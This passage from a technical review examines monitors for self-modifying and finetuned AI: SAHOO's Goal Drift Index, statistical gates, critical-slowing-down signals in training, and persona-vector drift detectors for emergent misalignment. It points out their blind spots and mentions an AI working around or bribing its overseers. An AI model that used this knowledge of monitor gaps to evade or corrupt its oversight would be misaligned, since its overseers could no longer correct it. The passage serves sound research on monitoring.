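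Developers could choose a safety score, such as the share of harmful requests that the system refuses. Because the gate accepts only updates that raise the score, it would then reject every update that makes the system more capable but leaves its refusals unchanged. Developers could avoid this by allowing a small drop in the score. But if each update may lower the score by one percentage point relative to the previous version, thirty updates could lower it by thirty points. Researchers who study the approval of medical software call this bio-creep, and one protection is to compare each candidate with an approved reference version as well as with its immediate predecessor.

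### SAHOO's drift index

SAHOO does measure change from the original version, and it is the proposal here that most directly tries to turn alignment into a number. Its Goal Drift Index is

$$0.38\,\Delta_{\text{meaning}} + 0.29\,\Delta_{\text{distribution}} + 0.21\,\Delta_{\text{structure}} + 0.12\,\Delta_{\text{vocabulary}}.$$

For the first term, the monitor converts the original answer and the current answer into embeddings, vectors that represent a text's meaning. It computes their cosine similarity $s$, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones, and sets $\Delta_{\text{meaning}} = (1-s)/2$. The distribution term measures how far the points in the baseline collection of embeddings would have to move to turn it into the recent collection. The structure term averages the changes in features such as length, number of lines and use of code blocks, each measured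 relative to the original and capped at 1. The vocabulary term compares how often each word or word fragment appears.

Suppose $s = 0.4$, so that the meaning term is 0.30, and the distribution, structure and vocabulary terms are 0.25, 0.50 and 0.30. The index is then $0.114 + 0.0725 + 0.105 + 0.036$, or about 0.33. The alarm level is 0.44. Even the largest possible value of the meaning term contributes only 0.38, so a complete reversal of meaning couldn't set off the alarm unless at least one other term rose too. (It probably would, since the distribution term also uses embeddings.)

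Sahoo and colleagues fitted the weights and the threshold on a small calibration set, whose size the paper gives as both 6 and 18 tasks. Experts labelled whether each answer showed substantial drift, and fitting the index to match those labels calibrates it to change, whether for better or worse. A model that replaces a wrong proof with a correct one may drift a lot, and changing one date in a true sentence can make it false with hardly any drift. The monitor computes the embeddings from the answer, so the index scores output even though the embeddings come from a network's hidden states.

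The improvement loop stops when any of five things happens:

- quality changes by less than 0.01 in three consecutive cycles;
- the estimated risk that quality will fall back below its earlier best exceeds a threshold;
- the answer satisfies none of its constraints, such as "don't fabricate facts";
- the Goal Drift Index exceeds its threshold;
- the loop reaches the maximum number of cycles, which was 20 in the main test.

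Sahoo and colleagues ran the loop with Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on 189 tasks, 63 each in programming, mathematics and truthfulness. In each cycle, the system used the last answer's scores to write a prompt asking for a better answer. The experiment therefore tested repeated revision, a much milder form of self-modification than retraining.

| Task type | Score before | Score after | Relative gain | Mean drift | Constraint violations |
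|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 0.672 | 0.795 | 18.3% | 0.320 | 0 |
| Mathematics | 0.689 | 0.805 | 16.8% | 0.330 | 0 |
| Truthfulness | 0.678 | 0.704 | 3.8% | 0.354 | 170 |

The last two columns are the most informative about the index. Truthfulness tasks produced 170 violations, including 91 fabrications and 48 overconfident claims. Their mean drift was well below 0.44 and only 0.034 higher than in programming, which had no violations. Readings within each task type had a standard deviation of about 0.12. An average can hide a few high readings, so a fairer test would compare drift in answers that broke a constraint with drift in those that didn't. Sahoo and colleagues report the averages by task type, which are not enough to calculate a false negative rate. The rule about constraints did not prevent the violations either. It stops the loop only when constraint preservation falls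 to zero, so the loop can continue after an answer that includes a fabrication if the answer satisfies some other constraint.

The paper also leaves unclear how often the stopping rules took effect. It gives the share of tasks that converged as 27.5% in one place and 91.5% in another, both times with the count 173 of 189, which is 91.5%. It also reports 3,780 cycles in total, exactly 20 for each of the 189 tasks, as if none had stopped early. Yet it reports that the tasks that converged did so after about eight cycles on average.

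Sahoo and colleagues also did not run the same loop without the safeguards, in either the main experiments or the appendix. They argue that an unmonitored loop would probably drift more and break more constraints. They may be right, but the gains could have come entirely from asking the model to revise its answers.

### Numbers an agent computes about itself

The gates described so far depend on an evaluator or monitor that the system can't change. Goertzel (2024), in *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution*, doubts that such protection would hold for systems at or above human level, because the changeable parts would work around the fixed part, or the system would persuade or bribe someone to alter it. He prefers to give the system goals about how its own goals may change.

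The mathematical argument assumes a contraction, in which every round of self-modification at least halves the distance between any two possible states. Repeated rounds would then bring the system to a single fixed point, whatever state it started in. Its goals would eventually become stable, but they would be the goals its designers gave it only if the fixed point happened to have those goals. Goertzel describes the treatment as semi-formal, with proofs only sketched.

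Buteau (2026), in *The Explosion Afraid of Itself*, argues that one kind of agent would find large self-modifications costly without anyone adding a gate. The argument concerns active inference, a theory from neuroscience in which an agent chooses the actions with the lowest expected free energy. This quantity has two parts. Risk is the gap between the observations the agent expects and the ones it prefers, and ambiguity is how unpredictable its observations would be even if it knew the state of the world. If the agent evaluates a change to itself like any other action, Buteau's bound is

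$$G_{\text{change}} - G_{\text{no change}} \ge C\,d_A^2 + C_{\text{risk}}\,d^2.$$

Here $G$ is expected free energy, $d$ is the size of the whole modification, $d_A$ is the size of the change to the agent's perception, and $C$ and $C_{\text{risk}}$ are positive constants. The distance between two probability distributions $p$ and $q$ is $2\arccos\sum_i\sqrt{p_i q_i}$. Changing the agent's estimate of how often a sensor lights up from 50% to 60% is a distance of 0.20. Changing it from 50% to 70% is a distance of 0.41, about twice as far, so the lower bound is about four times as high. The bounds also add up along a path. After ten equal changes to perception in the same direction, the lower bound on total ambiguity is $1 + 4 + 9 + \dots + 100 = 385$ times the bound for the first change.

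The bound depends on four assumptions. The agent must judge self-modifications by the same quantity as its other actions, and it must lack the computing power to simulate its successor exactly. A larger change in the model must produce at least a proportionally larger change in behaviour, and the agent's observations must reveal the parts that change. The risk term also requires that the agent already expects to get roughly what it prefers, so that it isn't "desperate".

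The step about uncertainty seems the weakest. The ambiguity penalty arises because the agent is unsure what its changed perception will be like. But a program that writes new parameters into its own file has their exact values, even if it can't work out all their consequences. In Buteau's own formula, the extra ambiguity is zero for an agent that is certain which model it will become.

Buteau tested the mathematics on randomly generated agents with 28 to 1,738 parameters. The ambiguity measure grew roughly as the square of the distance, with fitted exponents between 2.01 and 2.08. Because the measure is approximately half the squared distance for any small change, this result checks the geometry rather than the agent's behaviour. Radical changes to preferences raised the expected risk by 0.0068, compared with a noise level of about 0.001, while most other changes had effects too small to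 distinguish from noise. Buteau leaves it to a future experiment to test whether an agent would avoid modifications that raise risk or ambiguity.

Even if the brake works, it isn't always desirable. It discourages any departure from the current model, so a misaligned agent would also resist correction. It is also weaker for desperate agents, for whom a radical change could remove between 0.21 and 0.38 of expected risk, compared with at most about 0.01 for the others. Buteau considers this appropriate if the agent is aligned and shares a crisis with the people it serves. But an agent may also be desperate because its model of the world is wrong, and then the brake weakens when the agent's judgement is worst. Buteau states that today's deep learning systems lack the properties the argument needs.

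Ando (2025), in *Emotion-Gradient Metacognitive RSI (Part I)*, uses internal numbers to start self-modifications. The agent, called EG-MRSI, keeps a vector $v = (c, e, n)$ of its confidence, its predicted error and the novelty it expects, each between 0 and 1. It combines them into a drive:

$$f(v) = e^{\,e^{\,1.2c - 0.8e_{\text{pred}} + 0.6n}} - 1,$$

where $e_{\text{pred}}$ is the predicted error, to keep it apart from the constant $e$. At the suggested starting point of $(0.5, 1, 0)$ the drive is about 1.3. If confidence rises to 0.9 and predicted error falls to 0.2, it is about 11.3. The agent modifies itself if and only if the gradient of $f$ is positive and its internal state contains enough information about the correct answers, measured as mutual information above a threshold $\Gamma$.

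The condition on the gradient gives the same result in every state, so it can't distinguish a good moment for self-modification from a bad one. The gradient has one entry for each input, and each entry is a positive number multiplied by 1.2, $-0.8$ or 0.6, so the signs never change. If "positive" means that every entry is positive, the condition never holds and the agent never modifies itself. If it means that the gradient has a positive size, the condition always holds.

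Ando's mathematical case for the trigger also has a flaw. It relies on a lemma that every triggered modification increases capability by at least some amount. The proof uses a Lipschitz condition on capability, which limits how much capability can change but can't show that it changes at all, or that it goes up. The framework caps the size of the gradient, which is meant to limit how strongly the drive can push each change, but Ando leaves safety certificates and rollback to Part II.

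### What crossing the threshold does

| Proposal | What it measures | Who computes it | What crossing the threshold does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical Gödel Machine (Wu and colleagues) | Evidence that a chosen score has risen | A protected evaluator | Installs the candidate |
| TRUST (Gao and colleagues) | Evidence that a chosen score hasn't fallen too far | The gate, with a language model allocating the budget | Installs the candidate |
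| SAHOO (Sahoo and colleagues) | Change in answers since the first version | A monitor outside the model | Stops the loop |
| Brake (Buteau) | Expected cost of becoming a different agent | The agent | There is no threshold; the cost competes with the expected benefit |
| EG-MRSI (Ando) | Confidence, error and novelty, plus information about correct answers | The agent | Starts a self-modification |

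These proposals can fail in different ways. The Statistical Gödel Machine accepts a change only when the evidence is strong enough, so a shortage of data blocks good updates along with bad ones. SAHOO continues the loop unless something stops it, so a fault that doesn't move the index can persist through every cycle. In EG-MRSI, the agent's confidence increases its drive to change, so an agent that was wrongly sure of itself would have a stronger drive than one that recognised its errors.

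Combining the stricter default with SAHOO's index wouldn't solve the problem. Even if a gate required strong evidence that drift was below 0.44 before accepting any change, a fluent answer with an invented date would still pass.

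## Can training statistics warn of an abrupt change before it happens?

A gate checks a change that someone, or the system itself, has already proposed. Ecologists and climate scientists have worked on the harder problem of predicting abrupt changes from a system's ordinary fluctuations. Many of their methods rely on critical slowing down, the tendency of some systems to recover more slowly from small disturbances as they approach a tipping point.

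The simplest model has one variable, $x$, which rests at 0. A restoring force of strength $k$ pulls it back to 0, and random noise of strength $s$ keeps knocking it away:

$$dx = -kx\,dt + s\,dW.$$

Here $dW$ is a random kick whose variance over a short time $dt$ is $dt$. In that time the noise adds $s^2\,dt$ to the variance of $x$, and the restoring force removes $2k\,dt$ times the variance. The two balance when the variance is $s^2/(2k)$. Any displacement shrinks as $e^{-kt}$, so the correlation between $x$ now and $x$ a time $t$ later is also $e^{-kt}$.

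With $s = 1$ and $t = 1$, a fall in $k$ from 1 to 0.1 raises the variance from 0.5 to 5 and the lag-1 autocorrelation (the correlation between one measurement and the next) from 0.37 to 0.90. At $k = 0$, nothing pulls the system back. *Universal Early Warning Signals of Phase Transitions in Climate Systems* (2022) lists both statistics among the standard ones for detecting this weakening pull.

People need both statistics because noise alone can raise the variance. If $s$ rises from 1 to about 3.2 while $k$ stays at 1, the variance also rises from 0.5 to 5, but the correlation stays at 0.37. In neural network training, using fewer examples per step can have this effect. A lower $k$ also makes the variance harder to measure, because a window of 50 time units contains the equivalent of about 50 independent measurements when $k = 1$ but only about 5 when $k = 0.1$.

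Whether people see a warning also depends on what they measure. Suppose a system has 100 independent directions, each with $k = 1$ and $s = 1$, and $k$ falls to 0.1 in one of them. The variance in that direction rises tenfold, but the total variance rises only from 50 to 54.5, and the variance in each of the other 99 directions doesn't change.

### Jumps that come without a warning

A system with two stable states is like a ball that can rest in either of two valleys separated by a ridge. The restoring force $k$ is the steepness near the bottom of the ball's valley, but the ball's chance of jumping to the other valley depends mostly on the ridge's height, $H$. In the standard approximation, the rate of jumps is proportional to $e^{-2H/s^2}$. With $s = 1$, lowering the ridge from 3 to 1 makes jumps about 55 times as frequent, even if the bottom of the valley keeps exactly the same shape. In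 that case variance and correlation give almost no warning, but they do give one if the valley flattens out and disappears while the ball is still in it.

Some abrupt changes in language models may come without warning. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (ArXivIQ, 2026) summarises work by Baherwani and colleagues in which some capabilities appeared suddenly and at random times, when the model happened to find the right attention pattern. Attention is the mechanism a model uses to select which earlier words to use. If the timing is mostly luck, the preceding training steps contain little information that could predict it.

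Chance can also produce apparent warnings. In *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, Boettiger and Hastings (2012) simulated systems that changed state purely by chance. When they selected the records that ended in a transition, common warning indicators had an elevated rate of false positives. This fits the valley picture. To cross the ridge by chance, the ball needs a run of kicks in the same direction, and that run raises the variance and correlation just before the jump. Selecting records that end in a jump therefore favors records with such runs.

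A simpler error is to judge an indicator only on data that ended in a transition. Boettiger (2012), in *Talking points*, compares this to convicting a defendant because the evidence would be unlikely if they were innocent. Suppose 10 of 1,000 stretches of data end in a transition, and an indicator rises in 9 of those 10 but also in 99 of the other 990. Studying only the 10 transitions would give a 90% success rate, although only 9 of the 108 rises came before a transition. Indicators can also miss transitions. Boettiger (2012), in *prosecutors fallacy*, points to work by Peretti and Munch in which detection failed at commonly observed levels of noise.

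One remedy is to study many cases instead of a few famous collapses. *Interpretable early warnings using machine learning in an online game-experiment*, by Falmagne, Stephenson and Levin, uses r/place, a Reddit event in which millions of users drew pictures together on one canvas. The canvas provided thousands of pictures to test for transitions, in which one picture rapidly replaces another.

### Losses that move together

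Hennick and Corlouer applied this approach to neural network training. They track the model's losses on a fixed set of examples, called the probe set, and compute a covariance matrix from the losses in a sliding window. For each pair of examples, the matrix contains the average product of the two losses' deviations from their own averages. Its eigenvalues measure the strengths of the separate patterns in which the losses move.

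The spectral heat capacity is the variance of these eigenvalues. The participation ratio estimates how many patterns contribute:

$$\text{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}.$$

Suppose the probe set has two examples and the window has four records. The first loss deviates from its average by $+1, -1, +1, -1$ and the second by $+1, +1, -1, -1$. The average product of these deviations is zero, so both eigenvalues are 1, the heat capacity is 0 and the participation ratio is 2. If the second loss starts to move exactly like the first, the eigenvalues become 2 and 0. The heat capacity rises to 1 and the participation ratio falls to 1, although neither loss has become more variable.

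If the 100 directions described earlier were 100 independent probe losses, weakening one restoring force would raise the heat capacity from 0 to 0.20 and lower the participation ratio from 100 to about 60. Both changes are much easier to see than the 9% rise in total variance.

Training statistics might give early warning because a new ability affects many examples at once. The losses on those examples should start to fluctuate together when training begins to explore the relevant change in the weights, before the average loss falls noticeably. Hennick and Corlouer prove that the heat capacity gives early warning of second-order transitions, in which the loss valley flattens gradually. They use the participation ratio to describe how the transition unfolds. If this ratio rises before the heat capacity does, several patterns of fluctuation are growing at once, and one of them later becomes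 dominant.

It is hard to set an alarm threshold for the heat capacity. If every deviation doubles, the heat capacity rises sixteenfold while the participation ratio stays the same, so a higher learning rate could trigger an alarm even if the losses have not become more coordinated. A window of 20 records can produce at most 19 nonzero eigenvalues, so with 100 probe examples the eigenvalues are unequal even when the losses are independent. Gradual learning can also make many losses fall together. The threshold therefore has to be calibrated for each probe set, window and training setup.

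Hennick and Corlouer tested the method in four settings:

- deep linear networks, which are simple enough for theorists to work out when transitions occur;
- the formation of induction heads, parts of a language model that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what came after it;
- grokking, in which a network that has memorised its training data suddenly starts to generalise, long after its training accuracy has stopped improving;
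- emergent misalignment.

The heat capacity gave an early signal in essentially all of these settings without any tuning. In the linear networks, the losses fluctuated together while the network turned towards a new direction, before it grew along that direction. But the researchers already knew about each transition and checked where the heat capacity spiked relative to it. A few successes on cases chosen this way can't establish a false positive rate. Measuring that rate would require fixing the probe set and threshold in advance, then counting the alarms in ordinary runs where nothing abrupt happens.

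The same number also rose for both grokking, usually an improvement, and emergent misalignment, a harmful change. Other measurements near grokking are just as ambiguous. *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers* (2026) tracks a coordination score for a network's attention heads. The score rose from 0.93 to 0.995 near grokking, then fell to 0.88 as the heads took on different roles, while accuracy held steady.

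Hennick and Corlouer warn that the method can't detect a change that doesn't show up on the probe set. In small tasks, a modest random sample captures most of what varies, but for a large model somebody has to decide what to include. If the probe set for the hospital triage assistant contained no rare cardiac cases, the assistant could get worse at handling them without affecting the reading. The monitor therefore still depends on what its designers thought to look for, which internal numbers were supposed to reduce.

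### The local learning coefficient

The local learning coefficient measures the shape of the loss around a checkpoint. It comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models in which many different parameter settings can give the same predictions. Imagine all the weights near the checkpoint whose loss is within $\varepsilon$ of the checkpoint's own. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks, the volume of this region shrinks roughly as

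$$V(\varepsilon) \approx c\,\varepsilon^{\lambda},$$

where $c$ is a constant and $\lambda$ is the coefficient. (The full definition in *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) includes a logarithmic factor as well.)

If a model has one weight and its loss is $w^2$, the region has width $2\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, so $\lambda = 1/2$. If the loss is $w^4$, which is flatter near zero, the width is $2\varepsilon^{1/4}$ and $\lambda = 1/4$. A weight that doesn't affect the loss adds nothing to $\lambda$. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) explains that $\lambda$ is $d/2$ for ordinary statistical models with $d$ parameters. For neural networks, $\lambda$ also depends on the data, so people can treat it as a measure of how complex the learned solution is.

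Nobody can compute the volume directly for a network with millions of weights. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) gives an estimate based on random samples of weights near the checkpoint $w^*$:

$$\hat\lambda(w^*) = n\beta\left[\,\text{average of } \ell_n(w) - \ell_n(w^*)\,\right].$$

$\ell_n$ is the loss on $n$ examples, and $\beta$ controls how strongly the sampling favours weights with a low loss. If $n\beta = 1{,}000$, and the loss is 2.00 at the checkpoint and averages 2.02 over the sampled weights, then the estimate is 20. For the one-weight loss $w^2$, the sampled weights have an average loss of $1/(2n\beta)$, so the estimate is $1/2$, which is the correct value.

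Another setting keeps the samples close to the checkpoint. If it is too strict, the samples miss part of the region, and if it is too loose, they move into neighbouring regions. The theory also assumes that the checkpoint is at a minimum of the loss. During training it usually isn't, so some samples have a lower loss than the checkpoint, and the estimate can be too low or even negative. The estimate also takes more computation than the heat capacity, which requires only the losses of checkpoints that training produces anyway.

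*Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) uses the coefficient to divide training into stages for small language models and transformers that learn linear regression from examples in their input. It compares these stages with separate measures of the models' behaviour and internal structure. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* applies the coefficient to networks that learn to sort lists, and *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads* uses refined versions of it to track how attention heads take on different roles.

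These studies relate the coefficient to how a model develops but do not test whether it predicts harmful behaviour. Dividing a finished run into stages is also easier than detecting a new stage as it starts, because the analyst can use measurements from before and after the boundary.

### Training runs that are about to fail

Early warnings are easier to test when the danger is that training itself will collapse. A loss explosion is a sudden, large rise in the loss that can ruin a run that costs millions of dollars. Researchers can agree on whether one has happened and roughly when, so they can check a warning against it without defining misalignment.

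*Spectral Alignment as Predictor of Loss Explosion in Neural Network Training* (Qiu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduces Spectral Alignment, which compares the inputs to a layer with the direction that the layer's weight matrix amplifies most. For each input, the monitor computes the cosine of the angle between the input and that direction. In a healthy layer, some of these values are positive and others negative, so the average is near zero. If nearly all of them have the same sign, the layer no longer distinguishes well between inputs. Qiu and colleagues prove that training then increases the amplification, which makes the activations and gradients grow too, but their proof is for a simplified network and assumes extreme alignment.

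In tests on two training failures, the average alignment fell before the loss exploded. The first failure was in a GPT-2 model that used low-precision arithmetic in Flash Attention, a fast method for computing attention. The average in one layer had fallen below $-0.2$ by step 6,671, and the loss exploded around step 11,000. The second was in the small language model Qwen2.5-0.5B, trained with a learning rate that was too high. The average reached about $-0.2$ by step 76, and the loss exploded around step 647. In the stable versions of both runs, the average stayed near zero.

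More familiar numbers were hard to interpret. Gradient size fell from 0.08 to 0.01 in the failing GPT-2 run, which would normally look reassuring. The spectral norm is the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch an input. A value of 7.5 was healthy in the GPT-2 experiment, but a value of about 2.5 came before failure in Qwen. Spectral Alignment may not need a healthy run for comparison, because zero is a natural reference point. Qiu and colleagues showed this for one matrix in each of two models.

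The lead times are probably optimistic, because the researchers first used the spectral norm to find the layer where the trouble started. In GPT-2, the abnormal norm became apparent around step 8,000, so someone relying on it during the run would not have known at step 6,671 which layer to watch. They could monitor every layer, but that would create more chances for a false alarm. The ordinary spectral norm, when compared with that of a stable run, already gave about 3,000 steps of warning.

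In *Mechanism-Aligned Observability for Training Instability of Large Language Models*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) start from a known fault and work out how it should affect weight updates. Low-precision Flash Attention can produce small errors that consistently push the weights in the same direction. Over 10,000 samples, consistent errors add up 10,000-fold, while random ones typically grow only 100-fold. The consistent errors should therefore concentrate recent weight updates in a few directions. One measure of this concentration is the stable rank, which is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the square of the largest one. It is 4 for a matrix with four equal singular values and close to 1 if one is much larger than the rest.

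Researchers deliberately made the arithmetic less precise while training a model with 8 billion parameters. At step 15,000 of the worst run, the stable rank of the updates over the last 500 steps was 51% of its value in a healthy run. The stable rank of the weights was still 96% of its healthy value, because everything the model had learned earlier hid the recent change. At that point the loss was still falling and the model's score on a language benchmark was still improving. The loss began to rise near step 19,000.

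In a milder version, the loss began to rise around step 36,000. Huang and colleagues also compute how the updates change the product of two weight matrices that determines the attention scores. For this product, their measure of diversity at step 35,000 was 25.8% below that of the healthy run, compared with 16.6% below for the updates alone.

| Monitor | Failing run | Warning visible by step | Loss rises around step | Lead in steps |
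|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral Alignment (Qiu and colleagues) | GPT-2, low-precision attention | 6,671 | 11,000 | about 4,300 |
| Spectral Alignment (Qiu and colleagues) | Qwen2.5-0.5B, high learning rate | 76 | 647 | about 570 |
| Update spectrum (Huang and colleagues) | 8-billion-parameter model, severe fault | 15,000 | 19,000 | about 4,000 |
| Update spectrum (Huang and colleagues) | 8-billion-parameter model, milder fault | 35,000 | 36,000 | at least 1,000 |

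Huang and colleagues also monitor routers, which select the parts of a large model (its "experts") that process each word. Developers sometimes track how similar the router's weights for different experts are, but adding the same vector to the weights for every expert can make them more similar without changing the router's choices. Huang and colleagues instead measure the entropy of those choices, which is highest when all experts are equally likely and zero when one expert has all the probability. Weight similarity is about 0 in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B and about 0.5 in Alibaba's Qwen3.5-35B, but entropy is about 94% of the maximum in both.

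Even for entropy, no single value is healthy for every model. In DeepSeek's V4-Flash, a working model, entropy is only about 50% of the maximum. In several of the training runs, entropy fell early and then recovered, so an alarm triggered by the first fall would have been premature.

Interpreting the update spectrum also requires a healthy run for comparison, because healthy updates can be concentrated too. *Training instability in deep learning follows low-dimensional dynamical principles* (2026) describes a monitor that learns what normal training looks like from undisturbed runs and treats departures from it as signs of instability. This suits a company that trains similar models repeatedly, but an agent that learns from its own users has no comparable healthy run, and a departure from its past behaviour may just mean that it has learned something.

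Outside controlled experiments, warning of failure has proved much harder. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, collected 682 real training runs and tested how well 11 language models and other forecasting methods could predict how they would continue. On smooth loss curves, the best language model's error was 66% lower than that from assuming the last value would stay the same. But on sparsely logged runs from Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, every method lost most of its advantage over that simple assumption, and none reliably identified failing runs in advance. The forecasters had training logs, settings and code, but no weights or activations, so the study doesn't directly test Spectral Alignment. Still, the results suggest that much of the success in the controlled experiments may come from knowing which fault to look for.

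### From a change to a dangerous change

Suppose a developer trains a network to label requests "allow" or "block". A second developer swaps the two labels throughout the training data, swaps the network's two output units before training, and then trains in exactly the same way. The two runs will have the same losses, gradient norms, local learning coefficients and Spectral Alignment readings. They will also have the same heat capacity if each run scores its probe examples with its own labels. Yet the second network allows everything that the first one blocks. None of these numbers can be used to identify the dangerous network, because the difference lies in what the labels mean.

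A probe set with fixed correct answers would distinguish the two networks by their losses, but the heat capacity might still not show which way a model was moving. Reversing the sign of every loss deviation leaves the covariance matrix unchanged, so the heat capacity is equally high whether the losses on safe answers are falling or rising together. People would have to look at the losses themselves to find the direction. Hennick and Corlouer report that the matrix's main eigenvectors, which show which examples move together, are directly interpretable. These eigenvectors could help someone decide what to test after an alarm, but they provide a list of examples rather than a single number.

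The loss can also stay stable when a small disturbance changes many of a model's answers. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training*, found a checkpoint at which they could change the weights by only $10^{-5}$ and, 200 training steps later, the model's most likely next word differed in 35.7% of cases and its benchmark answers in 16.2%. Its validation loss barely moved. They identified the checkpoint with a score for how sensitive training is to small disturbances. Stabilising training at the times the score indicated reduced the disagreement about the next word to 0.83%, but raised the validation loss by 0.11. The score predicts that a small disturbance will change many answers, but not whether the new answers will be worse.

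Prakash and Martin (2026), in *Detecting overfitting in Neural Networks during long-horizon grokking using Random Matrix Theory*, randomise the entries of each weight matrix and look for patterns too strong for chance to explain. These "Correlation Traps" grew as a network's accuracy on new data fell while its training accuracy stayed high. Because some traps are harmless, the researchers add a second test, in which they feed random data through the network and compare its outputs to see whether a trap matters. This test still concerns only generalisation, so a model could pass it and still give dangerous advice.

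*Decomposing Behavioral Phase Transitions in LLMs* (Arnold and Lörch) studies emergent misalignment more directly. It uses statistical methods to detect a rapid change in a model's outputs during finetuning, then has another language model answer plain-English questions about those outputs to describe what changed. This method needs the model's answers, so it loses some of the computational advantage of internal numbers. A statistic that takes little compute could still be used to decide when to run such tests. Another option is to track a number whose meaning is set in advance, by measuring how far activations have moved along a direction associated with harmful behaviour.

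## Does drift in a model's activations track misalignment during training?

A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a character trait, such as evil or sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced the method in 2025. It requires only a plain-language description of the trait, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. A language model uses the description to write contrasting prompts that tell the model under study to show or suppress the trait. The vector is the difference between the model's average activations under the two sets of prompts.

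According to *Where is the Mind?* (2026), these vectors could predict and control the changes in personality that narrow finetuning produced. There is a simple case in which a projection has to predict them. Suppose that $v$ is a persona vector of length one, and that finetuning does nothing except add $\alpha v$ to the activations $h$ on every input. The new reading is

$$(h + \alpha v)\cdot v = h\cdot v + \alpha,$$

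so it rises by exactly $\alpha$. Researchers can also add $\alpha v$ themselves while the original model runs, a technique known as steering, and the steered model would then behave just like the finetuned one. Developers could therefore find out in advance what a rise of $\alpha$ does to behaviour.

Real finetuning also moves the activations in directions perpendicular to $v$, and monitoring a persona vector for evil does not detect a harmful change that lies entirely in those directions.

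### Seven directions and one prediction

Nghiem and colleagues tried to cover more of the possible changes by using seven directions: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), sycophancy and confidence. They extracted all seven from each model before finetuning it. They read the activations at a layer where steering with the directions strongly affected the model's answers without making them incoherent.

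During finetuning, the monitor takes a reading every ten steps. It runs 115 neutral prompts through the current checkpoint, such as a request to explain how neural networks learn or a question about favourite music. It records the activations at the end of each prompt, before the model writes anything, and averages them. If $\bar h_0$ is this average for the original model and $\bar h_k$ is the average at checkpoint $k$, the drift along the direction $d_t$ for trait $t$ is

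$$\Delta s_t = \frac{(\bar h_k - \bar h_0)\cdot d_t}{\lVert \bar h_0 \rVert}.$$

For example, if the projection onto honesty falls from 5 to 3 and $\bar h_0$ has length 20, the honesty drift is $-0.1$. Dividing by the length makes drifts comparable across models, whose activations differ in size by a factor of up to about 80. The seven drifts form the drift vector.

A random forest then converts the drift vector into a predicted misalignment rate. It consists of many decision trees, each of which sorts checkpoints with yes-or-no questions such as "has honesty fallen by more than 0.08?" The prediction is an average of the misalignment rates of the calibration checkpoints that the trees grouped with the new one. The monitor still reduces seven measurements to a single number, and it flags the checkpoint if that number is above 6%.

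To measure how often each checkpoint gave misaligned answers, Nghiem and colleagues asked it 72 open-ended questions and had GPT-4o grade the answers. With 72 usable answers, four misaligned ones give a rate of 5.6% and five give 6.9%, so a single answer can move a checkpoint across the 6% line that decides whether it counts as dangerous. If a model's true rate were 6%, chance would typically move the measured rate by almost 3 percentage points. The labels don't seem to depend much on the grader, though. When Gemini 2.5 Flash graded the same answers, it put the final checkpoint of each of the 36 test runs on the same side of the line as GPT-4o had.

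The researchers finetuned four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (LLaMA, Mistral, Qwen and Gemma) using LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. For calibration, they used datasets of insecure code, harmful medical advice and school maths problems, plus a mostly harmless mixture that included some compliance with harmful requests. The 468 test checkpoints came from training on three other datasets: number sequences with sinister associations, risky financial advice, and subtly false professional advice.

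| Reading | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven-number profile | 1.8% | 2.0% | 0.989 |
| Main drift axis alone | 18.9% | 4.8% | 0.939 |
| Persona vector for evil | 3.7% | 25.5% | 0.939 |
| Size of activation drift | 24.0% | 2.0% | 0.959 |
| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% | 0.763 |
| Size of weight update | 50.2% | 16.7% | 0.760 |

The seven-number profile missed 4 dangerous checkpoints and flagged 5 safe ones. The persona vector, which Nghiem and colleagues rebuilt for each model from pairs of evil and helpful answers, missed 8 and flagged 64 safe ones. The difference in misses could be due to chance, because there were only 36 runs and checkpoints from the same run resemble each other, but the difference in false positives is too large to be explained that way.

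Directions associated with alignment carry information that random or unrelated directions lack, so the profile's success isn't just a result of having seven numbers. Seven random directions missed 43.9% of dangerous checkpoints, and seven directions for unrelated qualities such as humour and formality missed 36.9%.

The headline figures depend on using a random forest. Gradient boosting, which builds decision trees one after another so that each corrects the errors of those before it, had a miss rate of 2.3% and a false positive rate of 11.6% with the same seven numbers. A linear formula had rates of 16.6% and 21.1%. On the calibration data, the random forest had slightly better balanced accuracy but gradient boosting had a higher AUROC, so someone choosing in advance could reasonably have picked gradient boosting and ended up with 29 false positives instead of 5.

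A monitor may not need many directions. Nghiem and colleagues removed the traits one at a time, using only calibration data to decide which to drop, and honesty was the last one left. A monitor that used honesty alone missed 2.76% of the dangerous checkpoints. This suggests that one well-chosen direction can catch most dangerous checkpoints, but the miss rate doesn't account for false positives, which were the persona vector's weakness.

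Choosing a smaller set of traits is difficult. The combination of honesty, harmlessness and corrigibility made the same decisions as all seven traits. But harmlessness, helpfulness and power-seeking missed every dangerous LLaMA checkpoint in the test data, even though their worst result on the calibration data was better than that of any other set of three. The traits that mattered most also differed between models, so keeping all seven reduces the risk of leaving out one that matters.

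### Equal drift, unequal danger

The calibration runs differed most along one weighted combination of the seven traits, called the main drift axis, which accounts for 78.6% of the variation. Movement along this axis mostly means less harmlessness and helpfulness and more power-seeking. That makes it a natural candidate for a single number, but the two LLaMA runs mentioned earlier had equal readings on it, even though the one finetuned on subtly false advice gave misaligned answers about seven times as often as the one finetuned on insecure code.

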